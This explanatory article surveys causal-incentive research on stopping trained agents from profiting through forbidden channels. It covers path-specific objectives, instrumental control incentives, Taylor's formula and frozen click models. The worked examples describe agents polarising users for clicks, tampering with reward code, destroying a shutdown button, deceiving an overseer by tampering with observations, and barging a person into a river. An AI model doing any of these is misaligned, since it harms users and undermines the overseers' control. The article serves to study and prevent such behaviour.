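# Forbidding trained agents specific causal channels of influence

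## What it means to forbid a channel of influence

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The results of the agent's actions are scored with a number called the reward, and training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. This procedure does not limit how the agent gets its reward. If the agent can raise its reward by changing a user's opinions or by corrupting the process that computes the reward, training favours those actions just as it favours useful work. One family of methods keeps the goal but restricts how the agent can pursue it. The designer chooses a causal channel, a route of cause and effect from the agent's actions to its reward, and sets up training so that gains made through that channel do not count.

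The usual example is a recommender system, a program that chooses which posts a social media user sees. If its reward is the number of clicks, it can earn more by showing people what already interests them or by changing them so that they click more. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. If so, posts that stir up strong feeling would help the system earn clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two further reasons why changing users could increase reward: more content is available for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of post can produce more engagement than a mild one.

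These gains arrive late, so they matter most for recommenders trained on long-term engagement, which are now in commercial use. Pinterest describes one in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026). The recommender raised engagement and retention in experiments on live users and now runs across several parts of the service. One of its rewards counts activity beyond a user's established interests, and it is hard to tell from that count whether the recommender served the user well or changed their tastes.

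To write a reward that encourages clicks and penalizes manipulation, someone must decide which opinions a user ought to end up with. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) lists several ways this goes wrong. There may be no defensible ranking of political views, or it may be unethical to put one into code. Where a ranking exists, the designers may be unable to state it precisely. Even a well-stated reward can be unenforceable. For example, if an agent alters the program that computes its reward, the new version may no longer penalize the alteration. Deliberate influence can also be illegal, since a trading agent that deliberately moves an asset's price may be committing market manipulation. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is this hard to write a reward for and also easy to harm by deliberate influence. It favors removing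 the agent's incentive to influence such parts over trying to reward the right influence.

### Agents, rewards and causal graphs

The vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a description of the state of its environment, $S_t$, and picks an action, $A_t$; one step later it receives a reward, $R_{t+1}$, and finds itself in a new state. The rule by which it picks an action from what it observes is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. In a task that ends at step $T$, the agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of the return:

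$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \dots + R_T$$

Because the return includes later rewards, an action can be worth taking purely for what it sets up. A recommender that loses one click today and gains five next week has a higher return overall. Counting later rewards makes long-term planning possible, but it also means the recommender can increase its return by changing the user's tastes.

Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent can't change it at will, because that computation defines the task. In practice, the reward program is a file on a computer, and an agent that can act on that computer might be able to change it. They also advise designers to use the reward to tell a robot "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game. Restrictions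 on an agent's means are in tension with this advice, because most of them change the reward to control how the agent achieves its goal.

To state which of an agent's effects should count, a designer needs a notation for cause and effect. A causal graph draws each variable as a node, with an arrow from one node to another where the first directly influences the second. *Causality: a brief introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues) uses the example of a lawn and a sprinkler. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of turning green if it is off. Seeing green grass therefore raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%. Painting the grass green gives no evidence about the sprinkler, so the probability stays at 30%. Painting is an intervention, written $do(G = \text{green})$, in which someone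 sets a variable from outside. The variable's usual causes then no longer affect it, and only what lies downstream of it can change.

A counterfactual is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose that it rains with probability 30%, that the sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and that either rain or the sprinkler makes the grass green. If someone switches the sprinkler off on a day about which nothing else is known, the grass is green with probability 30%. But on a day when the sprinkler was in fact running, there was no rain, so the grass would certainly not have been green without the sprinkler. The intervention is the same in both cases, but the counterfactual also depends on what is known about the actual day.

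In the recommender's graph, posts influence clicks directly, because some posts attract more of them, and indirectly, through the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues write $U_{O_d}$ for the clicks a default post would get from a user with the opinions that a different post, $d$, would have produced. In this quantity, $d$ affects clicks only through opinions. Closing the opinion channel while leaving the direct one open requires a second quantity, the clicks $d$ would get from a user with the opinions the default post would have produced. A method that forbids the opinion channel has to compute or approximate something like this second quantity, even though no real user both sees $d$ and has the opinions the default post would have produced.

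### Using a variable, changing it, and keeping it constant

An agent may change its users' opinions even when it gains nothing by doing so. In this invented example, a recommender does gain from making its user angry. It chooses between a gardening post and an angry political one. The gardening post gets 6 clicks today and leaves the user's mood unchanged, so the user clicks another 6 times tomorrow. The political post gets only 4 clicks today, but it makes the user angrier, and the angrier user clicks 10 times tomorrow. An ordinary agent shows the political post because its total is 14 clicks rather than 12. If the agent instead scores tomorrow's clicks as if the user's mood were what the gardening post would have left, the political post is worth only 4 + 6 = 10, and the agent shows the gardening post. The anger was therefore a means of getting clicks, since the ordinary agent would not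 have chosen the political post without it.

Suppose the political post earns 7 clicks today instead of 4. It then scores 13 against the gardening post's 12, even with the opinion channel closed, so the agent shows it and the user still ends up angrier. The anger is a side effect, a change that the agent causes but that its reward does not depend on. To prevent it, the designer needs another rule, such as a penalty for altering opinions. The full totals are 17 and 12, so any penalty above 5 would make the agent choose the gardening post again. But penalizing every departure from the user's starting opinions gives the agent an incentive to preserve them, and with enough influence it could keep people from changing their minds for reasons of their own.

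Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, mention a test, due to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, that separates a means from a side effect: would the agent act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable? With the 4-click political post it would, and with the 7-click one it would not. (The technical term for an agent's stake in a variable it can influence is an instrumental control incentive, and it leaves side effects out.)

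The test is hard to run on a real platform. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, with 4,965 of them finishing the study. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm raised a composite measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not change partisanship. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already used to it, and the paper's partial explanation is that they kept following the activist accounts it had led them to. These results don't show whether the feed raised engagement *by* changing opinions. Settling that would require knowing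 what the feed would have shown to users whose opinions could not change.

A simulation by Carroll and colleagues gives some idea of how large side effects can be. It compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a myopic one, which optimizes only immediate engagement and so has no incentive to change a user's later tastes. Both shifted the simulated users' preferences. On the study's measure of unwanted shift, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than a recommender penalized for such shifts. Removing the incentive therefore left much of the influence in place in that environment.

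Forbidding a channel is also narrower than forbidding influence over a variable. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI agents, describes a case where the broader ban would be a mistake. A person observes an agent and decides whether to override it. The agent can affect what the person observes by behaving well or by tampering with the observation directly. Both routes run through the observation, so a test that checks only whether the agent's reward depends on it can't distinguish honesty from deception. In the deceptive case, the agent would still benefit from controlling the observation even if the observation no longer depended on the agent's real conduct.

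### Restrictions that act through training

A designer can also block a channel physically, such as by running the agent on a machine with no write access to the reward program, or give the agent a written instruction to leave that program alone. A barrier doesn't remove the reward for using the channel, so if the agent finds a gap in the barrier during training, training will reinforce exploiting it. An instruction is another input to the agent, and it works to the extent that earlier training produced a policy that follows instructions. The methods discussed here change the training signal, with the aim that the agent gains no reward from using the forbidden channel even when it is open.

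The reward signal is often absent once the system is in use. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that a deployed policy with frozen parameters may receive no reward at all. They expect it to keep acting as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. Any guarantee about such a system's behaviour depends on that expectation, which is a claim about what a network learns in training and does not follow from the graph.

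Designers have changed the signal in several ways. A path-specific objective, proposed by Farquhar and colleagues, counts only the effects of an action on reward that do not pass through a chosen variable. An impact measure subtracts a penalty for how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened had it done nothing. A counterfactual oracle answers questions but earns reward only in episodes where nobody reads its answer, so it cannot earn reward by making self-fulfilling prophecies. *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, stops later rewards from training earlier steps, and it includes a proof that the agent then lacks the incentive an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has to control later states and rewards.

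### Taylor's proposal of 2016

Jessica Taylor gave an early general formula for the idea in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), crediting Chris Olah with the original thought. Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the thing whose influence it should ignore, and $C$ the outcome, with utility $U(C)$. In Taylor's example $C$ is the reward the agent receives and $B$ is the source code of the program that computes it. The agent should raise its reward while treating the code as given. Taylor scores a candidate distribution over actions, $d'$, against the distribution the agent really follows, $d$:

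$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

The formula draws the action twice, once from $d$ to determine $B$ and once from $d'$ to determine everything else. The agent's behaviour $d$ is optimal if no alternative $d'$ scores higher when $d$ still determines $B$. The agent therefore uses realistic probabilities for $B$ but gets no credit for changing them. Kakutani's fixed point theorem guarantees that an optimal $d$ exists, though it may have to be a random mixture of actions.

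Taylor illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. If the button stays unpressed, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips. If the button is pressed, its utility is higher if it shuts down.

| Action | Button in fact | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
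| Make 10 paperclips | pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the button ends up pressed. Shutting down scores $10p$, making ten paperclips scores $10(1-p)$, pressing the button scores $5p$, and destroying it scores $9(1-p)$. If $p$ is above one half, the agent does best to shut down, but then the button stays unpressed and $p$ is zero. If $p$ is below one half, it does best to make paperclips, but then someone presses the button and $p$ is one. The only stable policy is to do each half the time. The agent then never presses or destroys the button, as intended. But although it scores 5 on Taylor's formula, its real utility is always zero, because it makes no paperclips when it shuts down and the button is pressed when it makes them.

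Readers noticed another oddity in Taylor's agent, which ignores evidence about whether the button will be pressed. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before choosing which of two products to make. One product pays only if the button is pressed, and the other only if it is not. It would be sensible to follow the coin, but Taylor's agent makes the product with the higher payoff, whatever the coin shows, because it treats the coin as irrelevant to the button. One commenter thought this was correct for an agent told to ignore the button. Another replied that a safe agent should notice signs of a coming shutdown and limit the damage, without trying to influence the decision.

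A reply from the same year, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016), simplifies the scheme by cutting the link from the action to $B$ and fixing the probabilities of $B$ in advance, using a separate distribution over actions that nobody optimises. If that distribution is random behaviour, which would never provoke anyone to press the button, the agent will be sure that the button is unpressed and will not check. A comment three years later described a worse failure, in which the agent enters a lottery and arranges for the button to be pressed if it loses. An unpressed button now implies a win, and since the simplified formula treats the button's state as something observed, the agent counts on winning in every unpressed case. Taylor's version blocks this particular trick by using $do(B)$, because setting the button from outside gives no evidence about the lottery, just as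 painting the grass gives none about the sprinkler.

Farquhar and colleagues later treated Taylor's rule as a special case of their own. Taylor mostly considered single decisions, whereas they allowed the protected variable and the rest of the world to affect each other over many steps, and they compared several ways of choosing the values at which to hold that variable. Taylor expected that $B$ would be difficult to define precisely in any practical application. Six years later, Farquhar and colleagues still listed drawing the causal graph among the obstacles, because in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables at all.

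## Finding the incentive: a recommender and its users' opinions

Before training a recommender, a designer can draw a causal influence diagram of its situation and check which variables its reward gives it a reason to influence. The diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are the agent's decisions and others are its rewards, called utilities. An arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it chooses. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram for a recommender that decides which posts to show a user. The user's original opinions determine a model of those opinions, which the recommender consults when it decides. The posts and the original opinions together determine the user's influenced opinions, and the posts and the influenced opinions together determine clicks, which are the utility.

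A structural causal influence model makes the diagram quantitative by giving every node except the decision a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random input, which represents whatever the diagram leaves out. The decision gets its function only when someone chooses a policy. The random inputs then determine every node's value, so an analyst can rerun the model for the same user, with the same random inputs, on a different post. These reruns provide the counterfactuals that separate the opinion channel from the direct one.

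### The incentive in numbers

Suppose a user starts out moderate, and a recommender fills their feed with either political or apolitical posts. Political posts polarise the user, while apolitical posts leave them moderate. A polarised user clicks on a political post with probability 0.9, whereas a moderate user would click on it with probability 0.4. A moderate user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.5. A recommender trained on clicks shows political posts, because a polarised user clicks on them more often than a moderate user clicks on apolitical ones.

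To see how much of that 0.9 comes through the user's opinions, keep the political posts but give the user the opinions that apolitical posts would have left. The click probability falls to 0.4. This is $U_{O_d}$ again, a nested counterfactual, with the apolitical choice as $d$. In general, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

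$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent has observed when it decides. In the example the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.9, so the recommender has the incentive. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt and colleagues explain the same quantity by splitting the decision into two copies, one of which acts only through $X$ while the other acts through everything else. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

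This is a fairly weak condition. Suppose moderate users click on political posts with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4. The recommender would now show political posts even if it could not change anyone's opinions, since 0.6 is also higher than 0.5. But the incentive remains, because 0.6 still differs from 0.9. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a stricter notion, intent. In one version, an agent intends to influence a variable only if losing that influence would leave its policy no better than the alternative. By this definition, the recommender intends to polarise its users when the probability is 0.4 but not when it is 0.6, although in the second case it still gets more clicks by polarising them.

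### Reading the incentive off the graph

A designer can rule out an incentive without knowing any of these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) from the decision through $X$ to a utility. "Admits" means that some choice of functions and probabilities for that diagram produces the incentive. The influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not, since no arrow leads to them from the posts.

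The criterion is sound, which means that an incentive never occurs without such a path. If no chain of arrows leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides, so replacing $X$ with $X_d$ changes nothing. If no chain leads from $X$ to a utility, then changing $X$ does not affect utility. In both cases, the two expectations are equal.

It is also complete, meaning that wherever there is a path, some model of the diagram has the incentive. In the proof's model, every variable on the path is 0 or 1, each node on it copies the one before, and all other nodes are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives an expected utility of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, expected utility falls to 0, so the incentive is present. Therefore, no test based only on the arrows can correctly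 rule out the incentive in more diagrams than this one does.

### Scoring clicks with a frozen model

Posts will affect opinions whatever the designer does, but the designer can stop opinions from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose training a separate model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks this model predicts. The model stays fixed as the user changes, so the influenced opinions have no arrow to the reward and, under the criterion, the recommender has no incentive to influence them. The predicted clicks still lie on a path from the posts to the reward, so the recommender still has a reason to find posts that the original user would like. In the example, the original user is moderate, so political posts score 0.4 and the recommender switches to apolitical ones.

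The effect can be larger over a sequence of posts, as Koen Holtman showed in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). In the example, a site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they decline. They click on a cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but one panda post changes their opinion of pandas so that they click on every later one. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. A recommender that ignores the change of opinion calculates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

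The frozen model can also leave the behaviour exactly as it was. If moderate users click on political posts with probability 0.6, those posts win even when the model scores them for a moderate user:

| Reward | Political posts | Apolitical posts | Recommender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | 0.9 | 0.5 | political |
| Frozen model, moderate users click on political posts at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | apolitical |
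| Frozen model, moderate users click on political posts at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | political |

In the last row the recommender polarises its users although it has no incentive to.

### Armstrong and Gorman's objection

Armstrong and Gorman argue that the frozen model can fail in a less obvious way. Their example is a mobile game that matches new players with stronger opponents to sell weapons. The player loses to someone with an expensive weapon, overrates it and buys it. A designer might try to stop this by rewarding the matching program for the purchases the player would have made with their original ranking of the weapons. That works if both possible opponents carry swords, because the player learns the same skills from either match and only the ranking differs. If the expensive weapon is a mace, the match makes the player rank maces higher and also starts to teach them how to use one.

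The program's data contains no player who has learned about maces but kept the old ranking, so either the ranking or the skill explains purchases equally well. If the program attributes purchases to the skill, freezing the ranking makes no difference and the program keeps promoting maces. Real data might contain a few such players, but they are likely to be unusual in other ways too. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys it for its looks, and whose purchases end up determining how the program treats everyone.

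The political example has the same gap. Political posts always polarise the user, so the click logs contain no moderate users who have been reading them. But the recommender's behaviour depends on whether such a user would click with probability 0.4 or 0.6. Because the logs only show polarised people clicking on political posts, a model fitted to them might predict 0.9 for everyone. A recommender scored by this model would behave like one trained on real clicks, even though its diagram has no path through the influenced opinions.

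One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that an agent with no incentive to influence a variable may still change it as a side effect. The concept captures the agent's instrumental goals, and the authors had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the protected variable on purpose. The author's reply covers the case where moderate users really do click at 0.6, but not the case where the model's figure of 0.6 is wrong because its training data came from polarised users. In that case, the model's error means the agent is still rewarded for polarisation.

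An earlier version of the paper, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), had warned that a missing incentive means little in practice if another variable can act as a proxy for the protected one. It suggested training the click model on data in which each user sees only one post. Holtman thought this would work but would discard so much data that recommendations might get much worse. Commercial recommenders also pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to tell a user's original opinions from their influenced ones.

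Carey later restated the reward as the clicks a user would give after seeing posts that change nobody's preferences. Nobody can observe those clicks directly, so Carey cites Carroll and colleagues for one workable set of assumptions that lets a model infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in what they click on.

Carey's thesis also defines side effects separately. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it. A diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and a utility are both downstream of the decision, even on separate branches. If moderate users really do click at 0.6, the recommender with the frozen model has an impact incentive on opinions but no instrumental control incentive on them.

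### Value of control

Instrumental control incentives grew out of an older and broader idea. A variable has value of control if the agent could earn more by setting it at will:

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] < \max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}]$$

where $g^X$ is any new rule for $X$ that uses the same inputs as the old one. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, analysed agents in these terms, under the name "intervention incentives". Their graphical test needs only a path from $X$ to a utility, after the analyst deletes arrows into the decision from observations that cannot improve it. The path need not start at the agent's decision. A recommender's diagram therefore admits value of control over the opinions its users held before they saw any posts, which it has no means of changing. Carey and colleagues objected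 that, by this standard, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately.

An agent can also have an instrumental control incentive on a variable but no value of control over it. In the political example, the recommender trained on clicks already polarises every user it shows political posts to, so direct power over opinions would gain it nothing, provided that polarised users click on apolitical posts no more than 90% of the time. If political posts polarised only 80% of users, full control would raise the average click probability from 0.8 to 0.9. Value of control is more useful for predicting which new powers would benefit an agent, while instrumental control incentives are more useful for finding out how it benefits from the powers it already has.

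### What the designer has to assume

A path in a diagram does not show how strong an incentive is, since the recommender's graph is the same whether polarised users click on political posts at a rate of 0.9 or 0.41. Carey adds that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it, and suggests that a proof might follow the pattern of known results about statistical dependence. In the political example, the incentive is nearly always present. As long as political posts are the best choice, it disappears only if moderate and polarised users click on them at exactly the same rate.

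The answer also depends on how the designer draws the graph. Carey, crediting Paul Christiano, gives the example of Q-learning, in which an agent learns to predict the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the designer draws the whole system as one agent maximising reward, the next state of the world lies on a path from action to reward, and the graph admits an incentive to control it. The designer could instead draw only the component that picks the highest prediction, with that prediction as its utility. The prediction depends on the current state and the action, so the next state is no longer on the path from action to utility. The program is the same in both graphs, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to reward. A recommender that ranks posts by their predicted effect on long-term engagement could look harmless for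 the same reason.

The definition is also about optimal policies, so only experiments can show whether a trained network follows the incentives in its diagram. Carey's thesis works through formal examples and reports no experiments on AI systems.

### Several decisions and several agents

The criterion covers a single decision, but real recommenders choose posts repeatedly. Everitt and colleagues describe two workarounds in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. An analyst can treat the whole policy as one decision, but then cannot tell which step an incentive belongs to. Or the analyst can hold every decision but one fixed, although in reality the others would adapt. The proof in *MONA* applies the criterion to each action separately.

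Carey uses a combination lock to show why the other decisions matter. The code is 9, 9, and the agent enters one digit at a time. The agent has an incentive to control the second digit if the first is right, but not if the first was 8, because the lock will then stay shut whatever comes next. Carey therefore defines four versions of a multi-decision incentive, depending on whether it must hold for all policies or only some, and whether those policies have to be optimal. The old test can still rule out all four at a given decision, if the analyst treats every other decision as an ordinary variable and finds no path from the given one through $X$ to utility. If there is a path, the analyst needs to know more about the policies.

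Progress on the rest of the theory has been uneven. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes several of these researchers, lists a complete test for value of information, which is whether an agent would do better by observing a variable before it decides. The test covers diagrams with several decisions, provided the agent remembers enough of what it knew earlier. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that forget, but there is still no complete test for them. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses a concept from game theory called strategic reliance. Decision A relies on decision B if changing the rule for B can make a previously optimal rule for A no longer optimal. In the lock, every second digit is equally good after a wrong first digit, but only 9 works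 after a right one, so the second decision relies on the first.

Adding agents can create incentives that a single-agent graph does not show, since other agents may observe a policy and respond to it. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a complete account of interventions in diagrams with several agents, but that same year Carey listed a full analysis of incentives in such diagrams as future work. The number of agents can also be uncertain. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) examines when a group's joint behaviour justifies treating it as one agent, whose goals may differ from those of its members.

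### Finding agents and graphs from data

Other researchers have tried to make the diagram depend less on the designer's judgement. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) describes an algorithm that builds an influence diagram from a causal graph and a value function, though someone still has to supply both. For each variable that contributes value of its own, the algorithm adds a utility node and connects it to the variable and the variable's direct effects.

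Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, start from experiments instead. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse on ice can choose to go left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to learn this, the mouse starts choosing left, which is evidence that its choice is a decision.

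The experimenters then cut causal links to tell a goal from a means. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse's choice stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a means. The same test for a recommender would change how strongly posts affect opinions and check whether the policy changes, then repeat this with clicks that do not depend on opinions. If the policy changes in the first test but not in the second, the recommender was using opinions to get clicks.

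Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under two demanding assumptions: the experimenters can alter every causal relationship in the system, and the agents respond optimally to each change. A trained network with fixed parameters cannot respond to these changes, so by their definition it is generally not an agent, although the process that trained it is. The experimenters would therefore have to retrain the recommender for every change. Carey notes that the result would still depend on which variables they treated as part of the world and which as the mechanisms that govern it.

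## Removing a path from the objective: the person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea behind the frozen click model into a general method for agents that act over many steps, and illustrated it with a small game. An agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long way round, it arrives too late. A person is standing on the shorter path, beside a river, and the agent can get through by pushing the person into the water. The reward depends only on the ice cream, yet an agent trained on it in the ordinary way learns to push the person, because the person's position affects how soon the agent arrives.

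### Delicate but stable

The method first splits the environment's state at step $t$ into a delicate part, $Z_t$, which here is the person's position, and the rest, $S_t$, which the paper calls robust. The two parts can influence each other, and the reward may depend on both. The formal setting is a factored Markov decision process, where "factored" means that the state comes in separate parts and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

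In the paper's terms, a delicate state is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm on purpose). A state also counts as subtle when designers leave it out of the reward to keep roles separate. For instance, judges may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. Similarly, a designer might not want an agent to influence a performance measure that a second agent relies on.

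Removing the incentive to influence a delicate state makes an agent safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability. They compare a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. Their parallel from computer security is a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. The method suits states like these, which accidents rarely harm but a deliberate attempt easily could.

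Stability is hard to establish because a single natural behaviour with a bad outcome shows that a state is unstable, and no list of harmless behaviours can rule one out. Any manipulable state is unstable under the manipulation itself, so what matters is how likely an agent is to hit on that manipulation while pursuing something else. The paper suggests that stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems a designer can isolate, such as a reward program, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political opinions. The case for opinions is weaker, since the paper itself imagines a user who would be radicalised by the posts they find most interesting. In a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, Koen Holtman gives the starker case where every available post changes the user's opinion, so the recommender will change it whichever post it selects. Carey wrote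 in 2024 that it was still an open question when protected variables are robust to unintended influence.

### Counting an effect along some paths only

To stop the agent from profiting from the person's position, the designer has to count some of an action's effects and leave out others. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, published a definition of these path-specific effects in 2001. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate it with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their graph, AZT affects survival directly and can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for pneumonia and painkillers for headaches. Pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers each affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only through painkillers. To study how AZT and antibiotics interact, a researcher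 might ask how AZT would change survival if antibiotics affected each patient as though the patient had never taken AZT.

Pearl's definition divides the arrows of the graph into a set $g$ that the researcher keeps and a set $\bar g$ that the researcher cuts. Each variable keeps its usual function $f_i$, but its inputs now come from two different worlds:

$$f_i^{\,g}(pa_i(g), u) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\; pa_i(\bar g)^*,\; u\big)$$

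The inputs $pa_i(g)$ come through the kept arrows and respond to the drug. The inputs $pa_i(\bar g)^*$ come through the cut arrows and have the values they would have had without the drug. The random inputs $u$, which represent everything particular to the patient, are the same with or without the drug. The path-specific effect is how much giving the drug changes survival in this modified model.

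Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ when part of its decision's effect on utility passes through $X$. Pearl calls this part a natural indirect effect. The path-specific objective leaves it out and trains the agent on the effect that bypasses $X$.

### From an effect to a training objective

In the agent's case, the treatment is an action $a$, the alternative is a default action $\bar a$, and the outcome is the return $\mathcal{U}$. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, once the designer cuts every route from the action to the delicate state, the path-specific effect equals

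$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

minus a constant that is the same for every action. This is the return from taking action $a$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, if the delicate state went through the values $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ that it would have had after the default action. The constant does not change which action is best, so the designer can train on this return directly. The procedure has five steps:

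1. The designer decides which part of the state is delicate.
2. In the causal graph, the designer cuts the arrows into later delicate states from the agent's actions and from the robust state. The robust state matters because an action can change it at one step and, through it, the delicate state at the next.
3. The designer chooses a baseline that supplies values for the delicate state.
4. A simulator runs each candidate action with those values in place of the real ones and adds up the reward.
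5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to maximise that total.

The arrows out of the delicate state stay in the graph, so the reward can still depend on where the person is. But no chain of arrows now leads from the action to the person's position, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on that position. The paper applies the criterion to one action at a time and assumes that later actions follow the policy the agent currently expects to use.

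### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues offer three baselines, and ordinary training corresponds to a fourth:

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | what it would become if a trusted policy acted from now on | the designer can simulate the whole system |
| Rule for the state | what it would become under a rule the designer writes | the designer knows how the state tends to change |
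| Fixed state | its present or initial value | the state changes little |
| Ordinary training | what it becomes under the agent's own policy | never, because the incentive remains |

The paper presents the default policy as the most principled choice. It has an advantage when the delicate state is about to change for reasons unrelated to the agent. Suppose a flood will soon sweep the person off the path whatever the agent does. A simulation of the default policy includes the flood, so the agent can plan to wait for it. An agent with a fixed-state baseline would assume that the person will stay put and would take the long way around. A comment on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* had asked for an agent like this.

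The other two baselines are rougher but need less information. One replaces the full simulation with an assumed rule for how a single state variable changes, such as users growing slightly fonder of their favourite topic at every step. The other holds the state fixed and needs only a record of the variable's value. The frozen click model is a fixed-state baseline because it scores every post for a user whose opinions never change.

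Whichever baseline the designer picks, its values must not depend on the action being evaluated. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by choosing actions that lead to favourable values, which is the incentive the designer wanted to remove. The dependence can also be indirect. Suppose the baseline comes from a rule that predicts a user's opinions tomorrow from the posts they read today. The agent chose those posts, so the rule reopens the channel.

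The values should not depend on the agent's current policy either, because the usual proofs that training converges would no longer apply. Taylor's formula let them depend on it, which is why the paperclip agent had to randomise. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless classify decoupled approval, a method for protecting human feedback, as a policy baseline that uses the agent's current policy.

### The barging game in numbers

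The agent in the ice-cream game has three actions, and their results depend on where the person is:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | reward 1, game ends | reward 1, game ends |
| Short way | nothing happens | reward 10, game ends |
| Barge | reward 0, person falls in the river | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges the person aside, takes the short way and earns 10. An agent given a fixed-state baseline that holds the person on the path takes the long way instead. In the simulation, the short way stays closed whatever the agent does, so barging gains nothing, while the long way is worth 1.

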